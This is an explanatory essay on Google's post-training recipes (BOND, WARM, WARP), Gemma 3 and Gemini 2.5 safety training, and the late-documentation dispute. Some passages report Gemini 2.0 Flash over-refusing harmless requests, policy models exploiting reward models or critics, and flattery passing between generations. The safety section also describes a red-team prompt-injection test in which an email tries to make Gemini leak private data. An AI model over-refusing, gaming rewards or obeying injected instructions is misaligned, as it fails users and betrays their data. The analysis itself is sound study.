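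The method starts with the probability that best-of-N sampling will return a given response *y*. Let π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) be the original model's probability of writing *y*. Let *p*<sub><</sub>(*y*) be the chance that another response from that model gets a lower reward than *y*, and *p*<sub>≤</sub>(*y*) the chance that it gets a lower or equal one. Then:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\times p_{\le}(y)^{N-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{p_{<}(y)}{p_{\le}(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

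The sum corrects for ties, including the chance of drawing the same response twice. Without ties, *p*<sub><</sub> and *p*<sub>≤</sub> are equal, so the sum is *N* and the formula becomes:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\times N\,p(y)^{N-1}$$

For *N* = 4, a response at the 90th percentile of reward becomes 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely as before, and a median response becomes 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 times as likely. The table gives this factor for other cases.

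| Percentile of reward | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.2 | 0.004 | Almost 0 |
| 50th | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 90th | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 99th | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.8 |

BOND trains the policy model to match these new probabilities. It uses the Jeffreys divergence to measure the mismatch. This is a weighted average of forward and reverse KL that balances mode-covering against mode-seeking. Sessa and colleagues weighted the two KL terms equally and found that this reduced both.

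The forward part of the training amounts to SFT on the best of *N* responses. The reverse part amounts to reinforcement learning with log *p*(*y*), the logarithm of a response's percentile, as the reward. This reward is −2.30 at the 10th percentile, −0.69 at the 50th and −0.11 at the 90th. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median therefore gains about 1.6, but moving from the median to the 90th gains only about 0.6, so BOND rewards avoiding bad responses more than perfecting good ones.

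BOND also ignores the size of the original reward. If two responses are at the same percentile for their own prompts, BOND treats them alike, even if one got an extremely high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND more resistant to reward hacking, but BOND still favors a response that wrongly ranks first.

The calculation takes a lot of compute and is unreliable when *N* is large, so the researchers use *N* = 2 and repeat. Training a model to match its own best of two, then doing the same with the improved model, is equivalent to taking the best of four from the original. For a response at the 90th percentile, the first round multiplies its probability by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The response is then at the 81st percentile of the improved model, so the second round multiplies its probability by 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. Together, the two rounds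 multiply it by 2.9, the same as with *N* = 4.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three responses per prompt, one from the policy model and two from an anchor model that slowly follows it. For the forward part, the policy model imitates the better of the two anchor responses. For the reverse part, it gets a penalty of log 16, or 2.77, only if its own response is worse than both anchor responses. A median response has a one-in-four chance of being worse than both, so its average penalty is 0.69, the same as log *p* gives for the median.

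Sessa and colleagues tested their design choices on news summaries with T5 and then applied J-BOND to the first-generation Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On the larger model, they compared it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, run at four penalty strengths. J-BOND reached higher rewards for the same distance from the starting model, and its reward kept rising without their having to choose a penalty strength in advance.

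The paper also states, as the earlier Gemma reports did not, that Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and the specialised models RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. The Gemma Team described Gemma 2's algorithm as similar to Gemma 1.1's, so Google probably used some form of BOND for Gemma 2 too.

### WARP: averaging policy models

WARM averages reward models, while WARP ("weight averaged rewarded policies") averages the models that learn from the rewards. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) merge models at three points in training to get more reward for a given distance from the starting model. They treat that distance as a measure of how much the model has forgotten.

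The first merge creates a moving anchor. After every training step, the anchor's parameters move a small fraction μ of the way towards those of the policy model:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}}\leftarrow(1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}}+\mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

With μ = 0.01, the original anchor makes up about 37% of this running average after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. The penalty therefore keeps the policy model close to its starting point early on and lets it move further away later. Sessa and colleagues also use a running average as the anchor in J-BOND.

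For the second merge, the researchers train several policy models from the same start and combine them. Let δ¹ and δ² be the changes that two runs made to the starting parameters. Ordinary averaging takes half of each. Spherical merging uses the angle Ω between them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{start}}+\frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1+\frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

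In practice, the changes are nearly at right angles. If each has length 1 and the merge weights them equally (λ = 0.5), ordinary averaging gives a combined change of length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, which pulls the merged model back towards its start. Spherical merging multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the combined length stays at 1. In the experiments, spherical merging gave higher rewards than ordinary averaging and took the model slightly further from its start.

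The third merge deliberately moves the model part of the way back:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

This reduces the reward somewhat, but reduces the distance by a larger proportion. The researchers usually set η = 0.3, which keeps 30% of the change. They then start a new round from the result, with two more training runs and the same three merges.

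The researchers tested WARP on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but within about 1,000 steps the policy model had moved so far from its start that they stopped the run. Fixed anchors kept it closer, but the reward soon levelled off. The moving anchor gave better results, and merging separately trained models improved them further. Varying only the order of the prompts made the runs different enough for merging to help.

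To check the result without relying on the reward model, the researchers compared the answers with those of Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B. "Slightly better" counted as 0.5, "better" as 1 and "much better" as 1.5, with negative scores for worse answers.

| Model with 7 billion parameters | Average score against Mixtral |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 0.08 |
| One REINFORCE run with a moving anchor | 0.07 |
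| WARP, first round | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.17 |

Since Google trained Gemma 1.1 with J-BOND, the table also gives a rough comparison between BOND and WARP. A single run of an older algorithm with a moving anchor came close to Gemma 1.1, and repeated merging did better than both. But the recipes may have differed in other ways, and even WARP's best lead over Mixtral is well under half the score for "slightly better". WARP also needs a lot of training, taking 46,000 steps over six runs to reach the third round, compared with 9,000 for one run in the first round.

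After the third round of WARP, the model scored 31.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 25.6 for Gemma 1.1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 57.6, compared with 56.4. WARP's gains were worthwhile but small compared with Gemma 3's later improvement in mathematics.

### How the methods might fit together

The three methods are compatible, and Sessa and colleagues describe BOND as complementary to the other two. A straightforward combination would use WARM to build the reward model, BOND to train several policy models against it, and WARP to merge them. The Gemma Team doesn't say whether it did this. BOND and WARP can both use a moving anchor. The "improved versions" could therefore range from small adjustments to a new algorithm that borrows from both.

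The team also had to combine three kinds of reward. It could have added them up within one training run, or trained separate specialists and merged those. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a later paper by other developers, shows that the choice can matter. It describes a corporate assistant trained for instruction-following, calling software functions and general use. Training on everything at once made the model worse at following strict instructions as it was optimized for the other rewards. The developers instead trained three specialists from one SFT model and combined them by spherical merging.

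Merging also has limits. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares each specialist's token probabilities with those of the merged model. On mathematics problems, the mathematics specialist was the closest to the merged model, and the coding specialist was also fairly close. Merging specialists that were not close in this sense brought no extra gain.

If Google merged specialist models to make Gemma 3, the model's refusals would depend partly on how much weight the merge gave to any specialist trained for harmlessness, whereas with a single training run they would depend on the weight of the harmlessness reward. The difference would matter to anyone trying to trace a behaviour in Gemma 3 to its cause.

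### Did Google use these methods in Gemini?

| Method | Models in the experiments |
|---|---|
| WARM | Small PaLM reward models, with PaLM and T5 models writing the responses |
| BOND | T5 and first-generation Gemma, 2 and 7 billion parameters |
| WARP | First-generation Gemma, 7 billion parameters |

The main text of the three papers does not report any use of the methods to train Gemini. The papers mention Gemini as an example of a modern assistant, and WARP also uses a scoring scale from the Gemini 1.5 report. Only the BOND paper links its method to released models, all in the Gemma family.

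This is weak evidence that the methods are specific to Gemma. Google has good reason to publish experiments on models that others can download, whether or not it also uses the methods for Gemini. The reward model in the WARP experiments was "the largest available", and the paper doesn't identify it.

The lists of contributors show a stronger connection to the Gemma Team. The Gemma 3 credits include all seven WARM authors, four as core contributors and two as technical leads. Ramé and Sessa, the three papers' lead authors, are also listed as core contributors in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The people who developed these methods were building Gemma, so Gemma need not have borrowed them from Gemini. They may well have shared the methods with the Gemini team too, but the papers don't establish that.

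Two model families could use all three methods and still learn different values, as with the Bradley–Terry formula. WARM averages reward models, whatever preferences they learned from raters. BOND makes the highest-ranked responses more likely, whatever the ranking favors. WARP preserves what the training runs have learned.

### What the scores show

The scores below are for Gemini 2.0 Pro and the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. All are percentages except the Chatbot Arena ratings.

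| Test | Subject | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 55.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 20.4 | 29.7 | 36.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 34.3 | 42.4 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 9.2 | 10.0 | 44.3 |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers based on a supplied document | 62.4 | 74.9 | 82.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference (Elo rating) | 1220 | 1338 | 1380 |

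Most of Gemma 3's improvement over Gemma 2 in mathematics came during post-training. Its lead on MATH was 7.9 points before post-training and 33.4 points afterwards. The contrast is even clearer on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Test | Gemma 2 before post-training | Gemma 2 after | Gemma 3 before post-training | Gemma 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.1 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 89.0 |
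| HumanEval | 51.2 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 87.8 |
| MMLU | 75.2 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 76.9 |

The "before" and "after" scores are not strictly comparable. On MATH, for example, the pre-trained models were given four worked examples and the instruction-tuned models were given none. But the differences in mathematics and code are probably too large for this to explain, and these are the two subjects in which the Gemma Team reports verifiable rewards. The teacher may have contributed as much as the rewards, since the team changed both parts of the recipe.

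After post-training, the 27-billion-parameter model's score on RULER, a test of long inputs, fell from 72.9 to 66.0 at the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, and the 12-billion-parameter model's fell from 80.7 to 57.1. The team reports significant gains in instruction-following, but on IFEval, a test of that ability, the largest Gemma 3 scored 90.4, slightly below Gemma 2's 91.1.

Gemma 3 came within three points of Gemini 2.0 Pro on MATH, but this is weak evidence that the two models had the same post-training. Every successful recipe leads to the same correct answers, and developers can reward those answers without sharing any data. In the distillation study of small Gemma models described earlier, teachers from OpenAI and Alibaba raised arithmetic scores to almost the same level. Scores near 90 also leave little room for good models to differ. A score of 89% doesn't show how post-training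 affected other behavior, such as whether the model flatters its users.

The large gap on SimpleQA doesn't show that the recipes were different, either. Models learn most of their facts in pre-training, and small models can store fewer of them. Gemma 3 scored only 0.8 points higher than Gemma 2, so its new post-training had almost no effect on SimpleQA. A large gap would probably have remained even if Google had given Gemma 3 the same post-training as Gemini 2.0 Pro.

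For alignment, it matters more how Gemma 3 responds to the 90% of SimpleQA questions it doesn't answer correctly. The report gives only the percentage of correct answers, so readers can't tell how often the model responds that it doesn't know, as the hedging examples were meant to encourage, and how often it invents an answer.

The Chatbot Arena ratings relate more directly to alignment, because they come from people choosing between two anonymous answers. Elo ratings use the same kind of formula as a Bradley–Terry reward model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Gemma 3's 118-point lead over Gemma 2 corresponds to winning about 66% of direct comparisons, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's 42-point lead over Gemma 3 to about 56%. Gemma 3's rating, from 8 March 2025, was preliminary and had a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

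In these ratings, people liked Gemma 3's answers almost as much as Gemini's, but possibly for different reasons. One model might have won votes for clear explanations and the other for a warmer tone. Researchers have to compare the answers directly to find out whether the models share particular habits.

### What the report leaves out

On the four levels of disclosure, Gemma 3's recipe mostly reaches the third, "method named". The reported settings are almost all missing.

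| Part of the recipe | Level of disclosure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Method named | The teacher, the choice of divergence and the improvements |
| Reward model | Method named | Its size, how many models the team averaged and the improvements |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Method named | The value of *N*, the length of training and the improvements |
| Merging of policy models | Method named | The number of runs and rounds, and the improvements |
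| Code and mathematics rewards | Method named | The problems and the scoring rules |
| Training against harmful responses | Step mentioned | Which reward measured harm, and on what prompts |
| Weight of each reward | Absent | Everything |
| Amount of post-training data | Absent | Everything |

The Gemma 3 report doesn't give the size of the reward model, whereas the Gemma 2 report disclosed that it was about ten times the size of the policy model. The Gemma 3 report also doesn't specify the languages of the human feedback or whether raters judged answers about images, although Gemma 3 handles many languages and all but the smallest version accept images. Gemini also handles many languages and accepts images, so these details would have helped to show whether the two families could have used the same human comparisons.

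The report includes ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to measure its effect. They cover the attention layers, long inputs, image resolution and the size of the pre-training teacher, but not post-training. The report therefore doesn't measure how much WARM, BOND or WARP contributed to Gemma 3, or how much the new rewards mattered compared with the new distillation.

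The Gemma 3 report gives the number of training steps for compression, but not for the reinforcement learning that preceded it. To make versions of Gemma 3 that need less memory, the team typically trained each model for 5,000 further steps to match the probabilities of its uncompressed version.

For anyone studying alignment, the most important omission is the reward weights. If a user asks for code that could damage a computer, a program that runs correctly might earn the coding reward, while a refusal might earn the harmlessness reward. Gemma 3's learned behavior in such cases depends on the relative size of the two rewards, and an outside team repeating the recipe with WARM, BOND and WARP would have to guess the weights.

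## Gemini 2.5: graded rewards and a fuller account of safety training (2025)

The Gemma Team didn't say which of Gemma 3's rewards discouraged harmful answers. A few months later, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team at Google explained how it trained the 2.0 and 2.5 generations of Gemini to avoid harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. The report covers the rest of post-training in only two paragraphs and a short section on "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

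### Methods and directions

Some of the team's statements name a method that outsiders could try to copy. Others give only the direction of Google's work.

| What the Gemini Team describes | Method or direction? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Better data for SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning | Direction | What counted as better |
| Using the model itself to help control quality | Direction | Whether it filtered, graded or rewrote examples |
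| More computation for reinforcement learning | Direction | How much |
| Verifiable rewards | Method | The tasks and the checks |
| Generative rewards from models | Method | The grading models and their instructions |
| Changes to the algorithm that keep longer training stable | Direction | The algorithm and the changes |
| Training environments with several steps and tools | Direction | The environments and how Google scored them |
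| Thinking trained by reinforcement learning | Method | The algorithm, the rewards and the length of training |

Using the model for quality control could affect alignment, because a successor trained on examples that an existing Gemini model helped choose may pick up that model's preferences. For example, a preference for flattering answers could pass from one generation to the next even if no human rater rewarded it.

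The Gemini 2.5 report doesn't define generative rewards. The term usually refers to a language model that writes an assessment and ends with a grade, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. The "critic" in Gemini's safety training, described below, is probably an example.

The team links the extra computation for reinforcement learning to both kinds of reward. A likely reason is that longer training gives the policy model more chances to exploit a flawed reward model. A check on whether a program passes its tests is harder to exploit, unless the tests are weak.

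Environments with several steps make rewards harder to assign. A model might have to fix a bug by reading files, editing one of them and running the tests. If it gets a reward only when the tests pass, the algorithm has to work out which of perhaps thirty actions helped. The report gives no examples of such environments, but it says the model learned from them to search the web, reason about what it found and search again to check its facts.

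On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 Elo points higher than 1.5 Pro, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 111 points higher than 1.5 Flash. The Gemini Team credits its post-training changes as a group, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Thinking

Earlier Gemini models answered immediately. The thinking models first write out their reasoning, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and Google used reinforcement learning to train them to use this reasoning to answer more accurately. Google began with an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024 and extended the method to every subject in Gemini 2.5. The model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the question, and users can limit that length.

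In the team's tests, a higher limit raised scores in mathematics, programming and science. AIME 2025 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The non-thinking Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.7% on it and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.0%, although the two models also differ in architecture and pre-training.

In Google's internal tests, the 2.5 models broke safety policies slightly more often when the test included their visible reasoning. Google describes its safety rewards as based on the models' responses and doesn't specify whether they also covered the reasoning. If they didn't, a model could learn to write acceptable answers after unacceptable reasoning.

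The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compares Gemma 3 with "other non-thinking open models", so researchers can't use it to study how reasoning changes Gemini's refusals.

### Safety training, step by step

Google's safety policies for Gemini 2.5 prohibit nearly the same things as those for Gemma 3. The Gemini Team adds two aims that it calls "helpfulness". The model should fulfil a request unless every useful response would break a policy, and when it has to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without assuming bad intent. The safety policy section of the Gemma 3 report lists only the prohibitions.

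The training then proceeds as follows:

1. **Build the measures.** The team turns the policies and aims into mostly automated tests, which guide development from one version of the model to the next.
2. **Prepare the pre-trained model.** The team filters the pre-training data for violations of its strictest policies. Since Gemini 2.0, it has also tested how easily the pre-trained model can take on different viewpoints and values, because this helps with alignment later.
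3. **Find prompts that cause trouble.** Other models and tools probe Gemini for weaknesses, and people do the same in conversation. The team tries to cover every safety policy across common uses.
4. **Correct the responses.** If Gemini breaks a policy or refuses a request that it could have answered safely, an automated recipe or a person revises the response. Gemini then trains on the revised version through SFT.
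5. **Apply reinforcement learning.** Gemini writes new responses and gets rewards from two sources, a Data Reward Model and a critic.
6. **Watch for side effects.** Automated tests run throughout reinforcement learning to monitor safety and other abilities.

The Gemini Team describes its recipes for step 4 as "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", a method Anthropic published in 2022. In Anthropic's version, a model uses a written principle to criticise its own response, then rewrites the response and later trains on the new version. It's unclear from "loosely" how much of this Google kept, and the report doesn't include any principles or instructions.

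Step 5 is Google's "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The Data Reward Model learns from human judgements, as Gemma's reward models do. For each prompt, the team generates a representative sample of responses, and people give feedback on them, often by comparing several at once. The report doesn't mention the Bradley–Terry formula or give the reward model's size.

The critic is a language model prompted to grade responses against a written rubric, and it needs no new human data. Google can change its grading criteria by editing the rubric, whereas changing how the Data Reward Model scores responses requires collecting more judgements and retraining it.

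### One prompt, two rewards

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food to make it sleep. At first, Gemini refuses and accuses the user of cruelty. The team would count this as a failure, because Gemini could have helped without breaking any policy. In SFT, Gemini trains on a revised response that warns about the danger of sedatives and suggests ways to deal with the noise.

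During reinforcement learning, Gemini might write the three responses below. The scores are invented. The example assumes that Google multiplies the critic's grade by a weight and adds it to the other reward, but the report doesn't explain how Google combines the two.

| Response | Data Reward Model | Critic (0 to 10) | Total with a weight of 0.2 | Total with a weight of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
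| Names a sedative and a dose | 1.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
| Refuses and accuses the user of cruelty | −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Warns about sedatives and suggests ways to deal with the noise | 0.9 | 9 | 2.7 | 1.08 |

Here the Data Reward Model wrongly gives the dangerous response the highest score, because raters usually preferred direct answers and few of their comparisons involved drugging animals. The critic's rubric forbids instructions that could cause real harm. The helpful warning wins when the critic has a weight of 0.2, but the dangerous response wins when the weight is 0.02.

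A policy model can learn to exploit a critic, just as it can a reward model, by using phrases that the critic scores highly. The people who write the rubric also have a lot of influence, and Google hasn't published it.

Even if Gemma and Gemini share a reward model, the critic makes the two families harder to compare. If Google trained both on the same human comparisons and the raters often rewarded flattery, a rubric that penalises empty praise could remove the habit from Gemini. Gemma would keep it if Google trained it without that critic. A researcher who correctly traced Gemma's flattery to the shared reward model could therefore be wrong to infer that Gemini flatters users too.

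### What changed in the models

The *Gemini 2.5* report compares each model's safety and helpfulness with those of the 1.5 model in the same tier. In the first three rows of the table, a negative number is an improvement. The team doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

| Measure | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
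| Policy violations, text in other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, answers about images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction-following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the safety policies less often than 1.5 Flash on text, but it refused many harmless requests. For Gemini 2.5, the team focused on reducing those refusals. 2.5 Flash became much more helpful but lost part of 2.0 Flash's improvement in safety, and 2.5 Pro was only marginally safer than 1.5 Pro on English text.

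The Gemini 2.5 report gives a single account of safety training for both generations, so the same named methods produced a model that refused too much and a model that was more helpful than its predecessors. Something else must have changed, such as the prompts, the rubric or the balance between rewards, but the report doesn't identify it. A Gemini model and a Gemma model can therefore share every method that Google names and still differ noticeably in how often they refuse.

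The team also used automated red teaming, in which Gemini models attack another Gemini model with ordinary-language prompts. Other Gemini models judge the results, and those judgements serve as the reward for improving the attacks. This can produce thousands of useful examples an hour. The table gives the rates of dangerous content and unhelpful responses that the attacks found.

| Model | Dangerous content | Unhelpful responses |
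|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| 2.0 Flash | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |

The rate of dangerous content fell from 43.5% for 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for 2.5 Pro. Among the Flash models, the rate fell with Gemini 2.0 and then rose slightly. These rates were measured under deliberate attack, so ordinary users would see far fewer violations.

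Gemini 2.0 Flash was 13.2% less helpful than 1.5 Flash on the standard tests, but red teaming found slightly fewer unhelpful responses. The results may differ because the red teamers looked for different kinds of failure or the judges applied different standards.

### How far to trust the automated scores

The Gemini Team warns that a model's greater willingness to answer borderline prompts can affect its automated safety scores, so it had people review the flagged responses. The reviewers found that these were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations. Most of the real violations came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in creative work such as historical fiction.

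This is reassuring about the increases in the first table, but it makes the small decreases less meaningful. If the automated judge raises many false alarms, a 0.9% reduction could easily come from its errors. The team doesn't report how many responses human reviewers checked. It had also recently updated the text tests, so readers can't compare those results with earlier reports or model cards.

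The team also uses failures from red teaming to improve its training data, so a lower failure rate may partly mean that Gemini has learned to handle the kinds of attack these attackers tend to use. The attackers also get no reward for finding a harmful response that the judges miss.

A separate group at Google, which tests the models with prompts the developers never see, found lower rates of policy violations in most media for Gemini 2.5 than for 1.5 or 2.0. This is better evidence that the improvement is real, but the report gives no figures for these results.

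Google reports a clearer effect from the adversarial training it added in Gemini 2.5 against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In Google's test, a malicious email tries to make Gemini send a user's private information to the attacker. One attack, which adds random tokens to the hidden instruction, succeeded 84.4% of the time against 1.5 Flash but 4.2% of the time against 2.5 Flash. It still succeeded 63.8% of the time against 2.5 Pro, down from 99.4% against 1.5 Pro. Google suggests that the Pro model's greater abilities limit the defence.

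### Compared with Gemma 3

The two 2025 reports describe different parts of the recipe in detail.

| Part of the recipe | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | An improved version of BOND | Unnamed changes for stability |
| Reward model based on human feedback | Averaged with WARM | Data Reward Model, with no structure given |
| Grading against a rubric | Not among the listed rewards | Critic |
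| Verifiable rewards | Code execution and known answers in mathematics | Named only as a type |
| Safety examples for SFT | SFT mentioned in one sentence | Sources of prompts and ways of revising responses |
| Averaging of policy models | WARP | Absent |

The two reports don't establish that Google used a common recipe. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* introduces its list of rewards with "This includes", so the list may be incomplete and Gemma 3 may have had a critic too. Both teams also describe steering the model away from "undesirable behavior". This wording suggests a shared approach to safety, but it isn't evidence that they shared prompts, rubrics or human judgements.

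The *Gemini 2.5* report, including its appendix, doesn't mention averaging or merging models and doesn't cite the papers on BOND, WARM or WARP. Google may still have used these methods. WARM averages several reward models into one, so the Data Reward Model could be such an average and the report's description of it would still be accurate.

Several people who knew the methods are listed as Gemini contributors, including Alexandre Ramé and Pier Giuseppe Sessa, the three papers' lead authors, and Johan Ferret and Robert Dadashi, who worked on WARP and BOND. But the list has more than 3,000 people on it and doesn't give their roles. The overlap makes it more plausible that Gemini used the methods, but it is far from proof that it did.

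### Nearly the same distillation

The reports agree most closely on how a small model learns from a large teacher. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and its largest model trained on 14 trillion tokens. Storing the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take about 3.7 billion billion numbers.

Both teams keep only a small part of this information. For Gemma 3's pre-training, the Gemma Team samples 256 tokens at each position, and tokens with a higher probability are more likely to enter the sample. It sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If *S* is the set of sampled tokens, the student's target for a token *i* in *S* is:

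$$\tilde{p}_T(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{j\in S}p_T(j)}$$

The student then trains to match these targets. Keeping 256 numbers instead of 262,000 cuts the data by a factor of about 1,000.

The smaller Gemini 2.5 models, "Flash size and below", learn from a "*k*-sparse" version of the teacher's probabilities, in which only *k* of them are above zero. The Gemini Team says that storing these probabilities multiplies the storage needed for training data by *k*, but that the gain in quality is worth it. The team doesn't give the value of *k* or explain how it chooses the tokens. It could sample them, as the Gemma Team does, or keep the most likely ones. The example below uses a vocabulary of five tokens and keeps three.

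| Token | Teacher | Three likeliest tokens | One possible sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D | 0.07 | 0 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

If the team always keeps the most likely tokens, the student never learns from the teacher about unlikely ones such as D. With sampling, D appears in some of the targets.

The Gemini Team adds that Google had already used distillation in the Gemini 1.5 series. This fits the brief remark in the later version of the Gemma 2 report and suggests that the remark refers to the smaller 1.5 models.

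This is good evidence that the families share engineering methods. It is weak evidence about alignment, because the technique compresses a teacher's predictions regardless of what the teacher has learned. Neither report identifies the teacher. Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, so one teacher could have served both families, but Google hasn't said that it did.

Distillation makes Gemma 3 a closer match for Gemini Flash than for Gemini Pro. Gemma 3 and Flash were both distilled from larger models, and either could have picked up its teacher's behaviors. The report doesn't describe a teacher for 2.5 Pro.

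### The dispute over late documentation

Outsiders could read none of this when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main documents came out over the following three months.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document on safety evaluations |
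| Late June | Google publishes the technical report |
| 29 August | UK parliamentarians publish a letter of complaint |

Critics argued that the delay broke Google's public promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025) cite three sets of commitments in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, covering safety tests, limitations and risks to society. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models.

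Criticism continued after Google published the model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Bankston thought the missing results might mean Google had released the model before it finished testing. Google called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it had tested the model before release.

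Google's other defence was that the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that such releases were a limited way to collect feedback, and that a model card would follow at the full launch. But TIME reported that Google had offered the model to all its free users a few days earlier.

The campaign group PauseAI organised the August letter, which called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Sixty parliamentarians had signed when it came out, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later listed 63. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers.

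Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of its other outside testers.

The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the commitments set no deadline, so Google can argue that a late report still counts. But a report published months after release can't help people decide whether to use the model in the meantime, and informing that decision was one of the main purposes of the commitments.

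The quoted commitments cover abilities, limitations, risks and tests, but not how a company trains its models. Google could have met all of them without mentioning the critic or the Data Reward Model. Its plan to publish a full safety report "once per model family" also limits what outsiders can learn about training. Bankston warned that fine-tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. The *Gemini 2.5* report mentions versions of 2.5 Pro from March, May and June 2025 but doesn't explain how their safety training differed.

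## Gemma 4 and the Gemini models since late 2025: what the newest documents say

*Gemini 2.5* is Google's most recent technical report on a generation of Gemini. Google had promised a detailed report for each "model family" in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), a model card issued that April. But by early December 2026, it had not published one for Gemini 3, which had been out for a year, or Gemini 4, which had been out for two months. Outsiders have to rely on model cards, risk reports and an informal experiment by Google researchers. The experiment reveals more about Gemini's alignment training than the model cards do.

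### What Google has published on Gemini 3 and 4

The eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* covers post-training in two sentences and a few list items. One sentence names instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. In the other, Google says its reinforcement learning techniques "can leverage" data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving, which leaves open whether it used all of these for Gemini 3 Pro. Google used an earlier version of this sentence in August 2025, on the card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

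The Gemini 3 model card's list of measures against risk includes SFT and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The Gemini 2.5 report uses that phrase for training with a Data Reward Model and a critic, so both were probably still used for Gemini 3. The card doesn't explain what a critic is.

Google DeepMind's April 2025 model card lists "vetted instruction tuning data", human preferences and examples of tool use as training data. The Gemini 3 card omits tool use and adds "reinforcement learning data", which it doesn't define. It also lists the data's sources, including licensed collections, Google's users and workforce, and text written by AI models. But that list covers pre-training and post-training together, so readers can't tell which source supplied, for instance, the examples of refusals.

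Later model cards refer back to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* does so for the training data, in a sentence that names the wrong model ("Gemini 3 Pro Image"). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says the model is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the same card for its architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for details of how Google processed the training data.

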